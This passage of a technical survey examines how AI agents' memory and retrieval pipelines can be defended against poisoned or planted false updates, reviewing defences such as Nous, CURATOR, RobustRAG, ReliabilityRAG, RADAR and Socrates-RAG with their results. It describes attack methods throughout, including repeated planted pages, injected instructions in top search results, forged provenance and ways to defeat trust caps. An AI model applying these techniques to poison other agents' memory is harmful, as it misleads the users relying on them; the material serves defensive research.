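For the two small models, three copies were far more convincing than one report, and a note explaining that all three came from the same wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three reprints should be as convincing as one report, and it accepted single reports 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the claims and also rejected every true claim about invented people.

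Repetition also does not distinguish genuine updates from false ones. When the claims concerned facts the models already knew, showing phi4 three copies of a claim raised its acceptance of false updates from 7% to 24% and of genuine updates from 5% to 20%. Developers cannot rely on a model's preference for credible sources either. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models have this preference, but that repetition can reverse it and prompting was not enough to prevent the reversal.

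A better remedy is to remove the copies before giving the model the evidence. Metales and colleagues grouped copied reports into chains and gave the model only the earliest report from each chain. Their text-matching detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. To catch those, they treated a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were new. This caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports of the same event.

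The experimenters inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, and phi4 initially accepted 57% to 67% of the false ones. With both detectors running and only one report shown per chain, it accepted 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, while Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer.

The model's judgement still matters after this step. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim found in two separate chains accepted 57% of copied lies. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source. An attacker can raise this chance by sending more copies.

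The detector recognised only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, usually adding details of their own. If an attacker writes two different articles from scratch, there is no copying to detect. Agreement among documents is therefore good evidence only when the agent has some reason to think their writers got the information separately.

### A memory that weighs reliability

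The calculation so far handles one report at a time, but a memory store can run it continuously, as Singh's probabilistic store, Nous, does. Nous did not beat last-write-wins on ordinary conversations, which Singh attributed to missing reliability scores. The update needs a score for each report, but the software that extracted facts from text did not provide one, so every report counted equally.

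Singh confirmed this on artificial sequences of reports. When every report had the same reliability score, Nous predicted the current value 67.1% of the time, and last-write-wins did slightly better at 73.5%. When the scores reflected how trustworthy each source really was, Nous reached 100%, compared with 74.3% for last-write-wins.

Singh obtained scores from real text by having a language model judge how confident each statement sounded. Phrases like "I think" lowered the score and words like "confirmed" raised it. In four kinds of scenario where confident statements tended to be true, Nous scored 100, last-write-wins scored 67, and a language model that read all the statements scored 90. In a fifth kind, where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous scored 0 and last-write-wins scored 42.

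An attacker can easily create that fifth situation, because anyone who controls a text also controls its tone. Singh wrote authoritative-sounding planted statements, such as an announcement that a database had moved to MongoDB and that someone had verified the move. These statements received an average reliability score of 0.96. Since Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring rules, the result shows that such a score can be gamed, but not how often real attackers would succeed.

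Singh's solution was to limit the score by the channel through which a report arrives:

reliability = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording).

A statement gets a high score only if it is confident and comes from a trusted source, so a confident statement on a web page can't get one. A hesitant statement gets a low score even if it comes from a trusted database. Singh tested this in a simulation where four trusted reports established the true value before an attacker sent false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate in percent over 400 trials.

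| Rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of all reports | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability from wording alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability capped by channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the planted reports the same trust as the others, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the trust levels, not the probabilistic updating itself. The experimenter had assigned the correct level to each channel, and the data were synthetic. In a deployed agent, somebody has to decide how far to trust each website, tool and colleague, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

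### Why the cap works and what it costs

A worked example, which is not in Singh's paper but follows from its update rule, shows why even 50 false reports had no effect. When a report with reliability *r* names one of *n* possible values, Nous multiplies the probability of that value by *r* and the probability of every other value by (1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1). It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

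Suppose there are only two possible suppliers, A and B, and the assistant is 90% sure of A, so the odds of B against A are 1 to 9. A web page with reliability 0.2 then names B. This multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, making them 1 to 36. Although the page named B, it raised the assistant's confidence in A from 90% to 97%.

When a fact can have only two values, A or B, a source with a reliability of 0.2 is wrong four times out of five, so its report is evidence against what it claims. Each further page from such a source that names B strengthens the belief in A, so flooding the agent with these pages works against the attacker.

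The same thing happens to true corrections. If the company really has switched to B and three honest pages with reliability 0.3 report it, the assistant's confidence in A rises from 90% to 99%. Singh measured the effect on accuracy by sending true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It was 88% when conflicting reports were rare and 21% when there were many.

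A report is neutral when the two multipliers are equal:

*r* = (1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1), which gives *r* = 1 / *n*.

For two values, the break-even point is 0.5. This agrees with Singh's finding that the defence holds against any number of reports up to a trust level of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The small gap is probably due to the limited number of false reports. Assuming the four trusted reports each had a reliability of 0.9, 50 false reports would each need a reliability of at least 0.544 to outweigh them.

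The break-even point falls as the number of possible values grows, so a channel with reliability 0.2 can go from safe to unsafe. If there are ten possible suppliers, each page with reliability 0.2 multiplies the odds of B against A by 2.25, and 22 such pages outweigh four trusted reports at 0.9. An attacker could cause this, because Nous adds a value to its list whenever a report contains a new one. If the list starts with A and B, pages naming four more invented suppliers would lower the break-even point to 1/6, which is below 0.2. Singh did not test such an attack.

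A developer could avoid both problems by treating an untrusted channel as uninformative instead of as evidence against whatever it reports. The developer would set the channel's reliability at or slightly above 1 / *n* and count all its reports about a fact as one. With two suppliers and a reliability of 0.6, web pages could raise the chance of B from 10% to at most 14%, however many there were. A true correction on the web by itself still couldn't change the supplier, but it would no longer strengthen the outdated belief, and it could give the assistant a reason to check.

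### When false text passes through a trusted tool

A cap on trust depends on knowing where a report came from. Singh also sent the planted reports through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. The reports inherited the tool's high trust level, and the attack success rate went back to 100%.

This can happen to the purchasing assistant without any special effort by an attacker. Suppose the assistant uses a summarising tool to get the latest information on a supplier, and the tool reads a planted page and returns a paragraph summarising it. If the assistant records "source: summarising tool", the page's content gets the tool's trust level.

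The defence is taint tracking, in which every item carries the trust level of its original source and anything derived from several items takes the lowest level among them. This rule returned the attack success rate in the simulation to 0%. But Singh only simulated the tracking, and the harder part is building a component that can follow text through real tools. A language model that has read a web page and a signed contract may produce a sentence that draws on both. Giving that sentence the web page's trust level is safe, but after enough steps most of the agent's notes would be at the lowest level, including those based mainly on the contract.

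Some memory systems already store part of the information that taint tracking needs. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, through which protocol it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later modification. This lets someone isolate all the memories that one agent wrote. But someone who knows which agent wrote a memory still doesn't know which pages that agent had read, so taint tracking would also need links from each memory to the items it was based on.

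### Why usefulness is a poor test

When a memory store has limited space, it seems natural to keep the entries that help most with the agent's tasks. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested whether this also removes planted entries. They worked with agents on small devices, where memory is scarce enough that the agent must keep deleting things. Their system, CURATOR, scores each entry as

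(value − λ × harm) / size in bytes.

An entry's value combines how often the agent is likely to retrieve it, how much it helps, and how compactly the system has stored it. CURATOR measures help without knowing the right answers by checking whether the agent's sampled answers agree with each other more when the entry is in the prompt. A clear, confident falsehood can produce this agreement just as well as a fact can. Harm has two parts. The first grows when an entry is very specific and far from the current work. The second is a provenance risk based on where the entry came from, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and whether it resembles an instruction.

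With four planted entries per run, the full score reduced the attack success rate to 0. The rate was 75% without the provenance part of the score and 79% without any harm term. It was also 75% when the agent kept every entry or deleted the oldest or least recently used ones. Planted entries survive deletion by age or recent use because attackers write them to look useful for the questions they are targeting, and because planted entries are not necessarily older than genuine ones.

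Removing the provenance part barely changed task accuracy, which fell from 60.5% to 60.4%. A developer who tuned the memory on accuracy alone would see no reason to include the provenance part.

The attack success rate of zero depends on correct labels and on the type of attack. When the attacker could forge an entry's origin to make it look like the agent's own work, the success rate reached 30% with fifteen planted entries. The provenance check also relies partly on spotting text that resembles an instruction, and CorruptRAG's announcements of a change contain no instructions. Wu and colleagues designed the check to admit genuine entries from other agents if they don't look like instructions and haven't reinforced themselves, so it could also admit a plainly worded false update.

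### Recording why a belief changed

All these methods need information that a note like "supplier: A" lacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing it with each belief. An entry would record how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the evidence behind it, how reliable the source is, and a vulnerability score that estimates how easily someone could manipulate the belief. A language model would propose changes to these entries, and a separate check, called a cognitive firewall, would limit or block any large change supported by little evidence.

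The purchasing assistant's entry about A might link to a signed contract. If a page then announces an urgent switch to B, the firewall should hold the change back because it is large and rests on one unverified source. Anyone who later asks why the assistant kept ordering from A can find the reason in the record.

Before letting agreement among several agents affect a belief, the proposed system would also consider whether the sources are independent, how much evidence they offer, whether they seem to be coordinating, and whether they all belong to one cluster. These are the right concerns, but the formula that combines them is only a sketch. Metales and colleagues found measuring independence the hardest step, even for news articles with known publishers and dates.

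A prototype gave encouraging results on two related problems, but neither test measured how it responds when a stored fact really changes. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks against agents' tools and memory, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, and the prototype blocked all of these choices while still allowing every safe tool. The 1% figure does not estimate how many genuine updates the prototype would reject. A rule that requires more evidence before accepting a large change could reject many of them, because the first report of a real change also has little evidence behind it.

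## Filtering a changing stream of search results

A cap on trust helps little when the purchasing assistant searches the web and gets ten pages from unfamiliar sites, but the assistant can still compare the pages with each other. If nine pages name A and one names B, the odd page is probably mistaken or planted, and several defences discard such pages.

### Agreement within one search

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the pages together, so one planted text can affect how it reads the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduce RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each page (or small group of pages) separately and then combines the answers, so one planted page can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

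The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the question has a fixed list of possible answers, and an attacker can get at most *k*′ planted pages into the top *k* results, each replacing an honest one. If the leading answer among the remaining *k* − *k*′ honest pages is ahead by more than *k*′ votes, it is guaranteed to win whatever the planted pages contain. For example, if two of ten results are planted, the attacker can't change the outcome when the eight honest pages split 6 to 2, but can force a tie when they split 5 to 3.

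Free-text answers are harder to count, because "A" and "the company buys from A" must count as the same answer. RobustRAG counts each keyword once per answer, keeps the frequent ones and asks the model to answer from those alone. Another version has the model read each page separately, then adds up the probabilities for each possible next token. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack of limited size, usually one planted page in ten. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

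This guarantee requires most of the pages that answer the question to be genuine. If only three of ten results name the supplier, three planted pages can produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues don't use rank or date to break the tie, because attackers can manipulate both.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does use search rank, on the grounds that search engines have spent decades making their top positions hard to manipulate. It also gets one answer per page. It then compares every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and keeps the largest set of pages in which no two answers contradict each other. If pages 1 and 3 name A while pages 2 and 4 name B, the sets are the same size, so it keeps 1 and 3 because they include the top result.

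If the NLI model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the pages are malicious, this method keeps exactly the honest ones. A second theorem covers the case where the model makes mistakes. If its errors are independent, its error rates are low enough, and at most a fifth of the pages are malicious, the chance of keeping any malicious page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

Those conditions are hard to meet. The probability that the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest pages must be below *μ*/*m*, where *m* is the number of honest pages and *μ* is less than one half. That means less than about 6% for 8 honest pages and about 1% for 40. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Its errors may not be independent either, since an attacker who finds wording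 that causes an error can reuse it on every page.

ReliabilityRAG still worked well in tests. With GPT-4o mini and ten search results, an instruction planted in the top page lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA from 77% to 49% without a defence, but only from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. It also works for long answers, where reducing each page to keywords loses too much information. When the model wrote biographies with an instruction planted in the lowest-ranked page, ReliabilityRAG scored 79 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and the undefended model 10.

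*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors instead of answers. It forms every combination of *n* texts from the *K* retrieved ones and turns each combination into a vector. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. The model answers from a weighted average of the texts in the combination at the ball's centre.

The guarantee limits how far an attacker can move that centre, provided more than half of the combinations contain no planted text. This is stricter than requiring more than half of the texts to be clean. Eight texts give 56 combinations of three. One planted text leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee fails even though six of the eight texts are clean. The main tests used eight texts and a poisoning rate of 20%, which is between one and two texts.

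A limit on movement does not guarantee a correct answer. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, the bound under the *PoisonedRAG* attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is not far from the 90 degrees at which vectors have no similarity. The measured results were much better than the bound suggests. On the same questions, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy from 26% to 62%.

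### Honest pages that disagree

These methods rely on honest pages agreeing with each other, but honest pages often disagree after a fact changes. Suppose seven of ten pages still name A and the three most recent ones correctly name B. An NLI model that makes no mistakes will mark every A page as contradicting every B page, so the largest consistent set will be the seven outdated pages. A also wins a vote. If its lead is large enough, RobustRAG's guarantee then protects the outdated answer from correction.

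Tan and colleagues also tested their method against CorruptRAG, the attack that presents a false answer as the latest finding. Across six models and three question sets, the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time. The tests did not include a single true announcement of a change, but it would probably fail just as often, because it too would differ from most of the retrieved texts.

### Votes that accumulate over time

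An agent that repeats a search can collect more votes, but the old votes delay its response to a change. Suppose the purchasing assistant gets ten pages at each step and counts every page it has seen. For the first five steps, all the pages name A. The company then switches, and every later page names B. Five steps after the switch, the count is 50 to 50, and B takes the lead only at the sixth step after the switch.

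The delay grows with the length of the history, so a fact that had been stable for 50 steps would take another 50 to reach a tie. It is also longer if some of the new pages are out of date. When a share *s* of the new pages names B and the rest name A, a change after *n* steps produces a tie after another

*n* / (2*s* − 1)

steps. With *n* = 5 and *s* = 0.8, that is 8.3 steps, so B leads from the ninth. If only half of the new pages name B, it never catches up.

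Counting only the most recent steps shortens the delay but also makes it easier for planted pages to win the vote. The table assumes that planted pages replace genuine ones among the ten results.

| Pages counted | Steps until a complete change wins | Planted pages needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| Latest step | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Last 3 steps | 2 | 16 of 30 |
| Last 5 steps | 3 | 26 of 50 |
| Last 9 steps | 5 | 46 of 90 |
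| All steps, after 5 steps of A | 6 | 56 of 110 |

If an attacker controls all ten results, the agent accepts the false claim as quickly as it would accept a real change, whatever the length of the window. A longer window therefore makes an attack harder but does not help the agent distinguish it from a real change. Longer windows are better suited to facts that rarely change, such as the name of a supplier, than to facts that change every week.

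*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes a method that sets the window's length from the data, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed one. The method lets the window grow while the data look stable and drops the older part when the newer part differs from it by more than chance would explain. If the pages named A for five steps and then all named B in the next, that would be a clear break, and the method could discard the old votes almost immediately.

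Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often adaptive windowing reports a change that did not happen and how often it misses a real one. But "change" here means a change in the data. If an attacker replaces the search results, the data have changed, so the method is correct to report it, even though the results still come from the same supplier. Adaptive windowing chooses the time scale, but the agent still has to find out why the pages changed.

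### RADAR's selection of pages

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a defence designed specifically for search results that change over time. It handles a single set of results much as ReliabilityRAG does, but it weighs how strongly the results agree or conflict instead of only whether they contradict each other.

The model writes a short answer from each page, and RADAR discards pages that yield nothing useful. An NLI model then gives every pair of answers two scores between 0 and 1: an entailment score *M*<sub>ij</sub>, for how strongly they support each other, and a contradiction score *C*<sub>ij</sub>. RADAR computes each score in both directions and takes the geometric mean, so the result is high only if the scores in both directions are high.

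From the entailment scores, RADAR calculates the centrality *v*<sub>i</sub> of each page, which is high when the page agrees with other central pages. Each page then gets two numbers:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *v*<sub>i</sub> · exp(−*i*/*k*)

*F*<sub>i</sub> = the average of *C*<sub>ij</sub> over the other pages, weighted by their centrality.

*S*<sub>i</sub> is the case for keeping the page and *F*<sub>i</sub> is the case for discarding it. The exponential favours pages nearer the top of the search results, which have a smaller *i*. With ten results, it is 0.90 for the first and 0.37 for the last.

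RADAR chooses the selection of pages with the lowest total penalty. Discarding a page adds *S*<sub>i</sub>, keeping it adds *F*<sub>i</sub>, and keeping one page of a pair while discarding the other adds *M*<sub>ij</sub>. This last penalty makes RADAR more likely to keep or discard similar pages together. Suppose a vague page has *S* = 0.3 and *F* = 0.4, so RADAR would discard it on its own. If the page has an entailment score of 0.5 with a page that RADAR keeps, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for discarding it and 0.4 for keeping it, so RADAR keeps it.

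Fifty pages allow about 10<sup>15</sup> selections, too many to try one by one. RADAR represents the problem as a network with one terminal for "keep" and another for "discard". Each page is linked to both terminals and to every other page, and the strengths of these links are the penalties above. Cutting links can split the network into two parts with one terminal in each, and the split that cuts the lowest total strength corresponds to the selection with the lowest total penalty. Standard algorithms find this minimum cut exactly, in a few thousandths of a second for 50 pages. RADAR then removes any remaining answer that is unlike the others, and the model writes the final answer from what is left.

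### The memory node, worked by hand

From the second step on, RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as an extra "memory node". This lets it discard the old pages and store about a kilobyte per question. Like a page, the memory node has a case for keeping it (support) and a case for discarding it (conflict), but RADAR calculates both differently than it does for pages.

The prior support *π* is the average entailment between the previous answer and the pages from the step that produced it. The new support *L* is the average entailment between that answer and the pages that have just arrived. RADAR combines them using Bayes' rule:

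updated support = *πL* / (*πL* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *L*)).

The same formula, applied to the contradiction scores, gives the updated conflict.

Suppose the previous answer is A, with a prior support of 0.8 and a prior conflict of 0.1. Most of the new pages name B, so the new support is only 0.3 and the new conflict is 0.6. Then

support = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

conflict = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14.

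Support is higher than conflict, so on these two numbers the old answer stays. Assume that the final answer is again A and that the same pages return at the next step. RADAR does not carry forward the 0.63 and 0.14. It calculates new priors by comparing the latest answer with the latest pages, which gives 0.3 and 0.6. The next update is then

support = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.16

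conflict = (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69,

and the old answer goes. Nothing new has happened between the two steps, and the pages naming B only had to stay in the results. Persistence has the same effect whether the pages report a true change or belong to an attack.

Because of the reset, a long record of support also has very little effect. If RADAR carried its updated values forward, the second step would give 0.42 for support and 0.20 for conflict, and RADAR would keep A until the third. It could keep a supplier confirmed at a hundred earlier steps for much longer. That would make attacks harder but would also slow the response to real changes, as with the pooled vote.

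This calculation ignores the links between documents, including those between the old answer and the new pages, and those links can easily decide the outcome. With an average support of 0.3 over ten pages, the old answer's links to them add up to 3, while its support and conflict can't exceed 1. So if RADAR keeps the pages that name A, it will almost certainly keep the old answer too, even at a support of 0.16.

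Persistence is stronger evidence when more time passes between steps. If an agent repeats a search after five minutes, it will usually get the same pages, and RADAR will count them as evidence again. A developer could avoid this by updating the memory node only with new or changed pages, but an attacker could still keep publishing new ones. The formula also treats low support as a sign that the old answer is wrong, which is reasonable only if the new pages are mostly honest.

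### A test on answers that change every year

Chen and colleagues built a test of 500 questions whose answers change over time, such as who is president of the United States. For each question and year, they collected the top 50 web pages from Google and added text written by a language model. The added text contained either a false claim or an instruction to give the attacker's answer.

The experimenters compared RADAR with RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG. InstructRAG has the model explain which documents are useful before it answers, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. None of these four methods has a way of handling history, so the experimenters tried keeping either all pages from earlier years or only the previous answer. The table gives percentages for DeepSeek. In the attacked runs, the top-ranked page contained a planted instruction.

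| Method | All earlier pages kept: accuracy without attack / accuracy under attack / attack success | Only previous answer kept: accuracy without attack / accuracy under attack / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.8 / 12.4 / 87.0 | 70.7 / 37.7 / 60.7 |
| InstructRAG | 73.4 / 61.4 / 34.5 | 83.1 / 57.4 / 32.7 |
| AstuteRAG | 73.5 / 54.3 / 13.0 | 64.2 / 60.1 / 7.7 |
| RobustRAG | 67.5 / 61.3 / 18.6 | 59.9 / 53.5 / 20.2 |
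| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6 / 53.6 / 42.7 | 72.6 / 50.7 / 43.1 |
| RADAR (uses its own memory) | 74.0 / 63.6 / 17.9 | 74.0 / 63.6 / 17.9 |

RADAR had the highest accuracy under attack, 63.6%, compared with 12.4% for an undefended model that kept all earlier pages. Its attack success rate was 17.9%, compared with 87.0% for the undefended model. Part of the accuracy gap comes from keeping all the pages, since an undefended model that kept only its previous answer scored 37.7%. RADAR did about as well when the planted page made a false claim instead of giving an instruction, with 63.6% accuracy and a 17.5% attack success rate.

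RADAR did worse than other methods on some measures. InstructRAG was more accurate without an attack when only the previous answer was kept, at 83.1% against RADAR's 74.0%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 72.7% and 61.3%. AstuteRAG had a lower attack success rate than RADAR for the top position with either kind of history. AstuteRAG may have benefited from the model's own knowledge of these public facts, which wouldn't help with a question about a private company's supplier.

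Chen and colleagues credit RADAR's results mainly to its design for changing evidence, because the version without memory reached only 54.1% when there was no attack. Last year's answer alone seems unlikely to add 20 points, since the correct answer changed between consecutive years 68% of the time.

The two versions also produce the final answer differently. The version without memory gives the model the selected pages, while the version with memory gives it only the short answers and tells it not to correct them, even if they seem outdated. The questions don't mention a year, so a model reading full pages from 2018 might name a president it knows from a later year. The stricter instruction would prevent this and could explain much of the gain. Testing both versions with the same final prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the memory node.

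Because its answers change often, the test is also a poor guide to how well a defence would handle a fact that changes every five years, where it would need to favour the old answer much more strongly. The accuracy figures combine years when the answer changed with years when it did not, so they do not show how many genuine updates RADAR missed.

### A minority can look like a majority

RADAR's failures show that honest pages can easily lose their majority. One test question asks who won the FIFA Men's World Cup, although the expected answers are football clubs (Barcelona for 2015 and Real Madrid for 2016). For 2016, the search returned many pages, but only one honest page gave a usable answer. When the attacker planted a page above it, only those two pages counted toward the consensus. RADAR treated the planted page as the consensus, discarded the correct one and kept the outdated answer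 from its memory.

The other reported failure occurred without an attacker controlling the majority. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many pages described this unclearly, and the model extracted only Ressa's name from some of them. These incomplete answers formed the largest group and displaced the correct answer. The same problem could arise with a question about a company's two suppliers if most pages mention only one.

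Adding a second planted page also makes attacks much more likely to succeed. On RealtimeQA with ten results, attacks on RADAR succeeded 11% of the time with one planted instruction in the top position and 30% of the time with two in the top two positions. For RobustRAG, the rate rose from 7% to 28%. Even two pages out of ten can outnumber the legitimate pages that answer the question. Developers should therefore count usable answers and treat agreement among two or three of them as weak evidence, even if the search returned fifty pages.

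These methods are also slow, because the model has to answer from each page separately. RADAR took 21 seconds per question with ten pages and 87 seconds with fifty, compared with 2 seconds for an undefended model. Nearly all of RADAR's time went into writing the separate answers. An agent that searches dozens of times during a task may have time to do this only for the most important facts.

### When all the first results are false

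If an attacker fills the whole first page of results, the agent cannot recover the truth by any method of counting those results. Repeating the question may only bring up more of the attacker's pages. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) instead has the agent search for a fact that would distinguish between the competing answers.

Suppose every search result reports that the company has switched to B. A real switch would require a contract, so the assistant searches for the company's contract register. The register lists the current contract's number, and a second search for that number finds a record naming A. The attacker's pages repeat the words of the original question, so they are less likely to appear in a search for a contract number.

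Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 invented cases about people, archives and storage vaults, which no model could know from its training. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages supporting the same false answer. The collection also contained an official record with the correct answer, but it was not among the first results. The agent could make two searches and read three results from each. A second agent had the same model and limits but wrote ordinary search queries.

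Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 cases correctly and the ordinary agent answered 38. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04). Both solved all 24 cases in which one record was enough to answer the question. In the other 24, the agent had to find a name or rule in one record and use it to search for another. Socrates-RAG solved 21 of these and the ordinary agent solved 14. The ordinary agent often failed because its second query was still too broad and returned more of the attacker's pages.

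RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which filters out unusual documents, received only the first search results. RobustRAG answered wrongly in all 48 cases, while TrustRAG answered wrongly in 24 and declined to answer the rest. The first search results lacked the evidence needed for a correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show that either method is a bad defence. Most of the improvement came from searching again, since the ordinary agent, which also did so, solved 38 cases. The more structured method solved seven more but generated nearly twice as much text.

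Zhao and colleagues guarantee a correct result only if the agent can reach the decisive record within its allowed searches and recognises what that record proves. They designed their test to meet the first condition, and the attackers did not plant false records aimed at the agent's follow-up searches. Outside the test, a supplier's contract may not be online, and an attacker who expects the agent to look for a contract number can also publish a false register.

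## Removing what a discarded item left behind

Suppose the purchasing assistant accepted a page naming B and saved a note from it, then learns that a fraudster wrote the page and deletes the note. By then, it may have used the note to write a summary of this year's suppliers, a conclusion that deliveries take five days and a plan to prepay the next order, which all remain unchanged after it deletes the note.

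Agents write a lot of this derived text. In an experiment from *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Memory systems also retrieve old memories when they write new ones, so a detail can pass from a message into a summary and then into another summary. The deleted text itself may also survive, as in version 2.2.1 of the memory library Mem0, which copies it into a history table.

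An agent that searches its store for traces of a discarded item will miss some of them. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether deleted information could still be recovered from related records. In 12 of 16 set-ups, facts that follow from a chain of relations survived clean-up most often. For example, one note might record that B's van comes on Tuesdays and another that the bearings arrive on Tuesdays. Together they suggest that B supplies the bearings, but neither resembles a request to forget who the supplier is. To find such notes reliably, the agent needs to have recorded what it based each one on.

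### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons, called justifications, for each belief. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a justification fails, the program relabels the beliefs that depended on it, then the beliefs that depended on those.

Suppose the assistant believes the supplier is A because of a signed contract. From this and A's published delivery times, it concludes that delivery takes three days, and therefore that it must order by Thursday. If the contract turns out to be void, the assistant gives up all three beliefs but keeps A's published delivery times. If a recent invoice also shows that A is the supplier, the first belief has a second justification, so the assistant keeps all three.

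A justification can also depend on the absence of certain evidence. The assistant might believe that the supplier is A unless it has a valid report of a switch. If a report then names B, the assistant drops that belief. If the report is withdrawn, the assistant restores the belief and everything that depends on it.

De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. With such labels, the assistant could keep two delivery dates, one assuming that firm A is the supplier and the other assuming that firm B is, until it found out which assumption was correct.

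These programs worked with explicit symbols and recorded reasons. An agent's notes are ordinary sentences, so a language model has to judge whether a new page contradicts one of them. Most memory stores also don't record why the agent wrote a note.

### How PACMI spreads a change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt truth maintenance to these notes. Their system stores memories in a graph, where a "supports" link runs from a record to a claim based on it, and a "used-by" link runs from a claim to a decision that relied on it. In a search, the system scores each record by its similarity to the question, then raises or lowers that score depending on which of four states the record is in.

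| State | Meaning | Question about the present | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing has cast doubt on it | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | It depends on something that changed | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 | +0.12 |

When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with the stored memories and decides which ones the evidence directly replaces. Those memories become "superseded". PACMI then follows the links from those memories. Records it reaches through a "supports" link become "needs verification", and those it reaches through a "used-by" link become "historical only". If several paths reach the same record, it gets the state furthest down the table.

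*PACMI* uses a hotel booking as its worked example, in which a memory about Hotel X supports a claim that the agent used in a decision. Suppose the memory is that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January, the claim is that it suits the trip, and the decision is to recommend it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out that day. The memory becomes superseded, the claim needs verification, and the decision becomes historical only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the first stays active, although a system that demoted records by similarity might have retired it too.

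The states then change what a search returns. Suppose a question about the hotel has a similarity of 0.80 to the old memory and 0.60 to the new report. PACMI adds a further 0.06 for new evidence. If we leave out two smaller adjustments, the new report ranks first for a question about the present, with a score of 0.78 against 0.58, while the old memory ranks first for a question about the past, with 0.92 against 0.70.

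Under these rules, the claim that the hotel suits the trip only needs checking. Oddly, PACMI demotes the decision based on that claim further than the claim itself, before anyone has checked whether the hotel is suitable.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. Each case had a question about the present, a question that wrongly assumed the old fact, and a question about the past. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six methods. The A-MEM method links related notes and retrieves them together without tracking which are still valid.

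| Method | Present | Assumes the old fact | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| Language model rewrites old memories | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| A-MEM style | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, and the A-MEM method made 29. Rewriting memories in place did worst because it erased the old values. In one case, it changed a user's recorded profession from accountant to data scientist, so the system could no longer answer what the user had done before.

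The spreading of changes contributed little to PACMI's score. Without it, the system made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). With only six memories per case and room for five records in the prompt, the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Spreading might matter more in a store with thousands of records, but this test did not measure that. PACMI gained much more from a separate check that looks for questions that assume a superseded fact and adds the old and current facts to the prompt. Without this check, it got 50 of the 100 questions of that kind wrong instead of 3.

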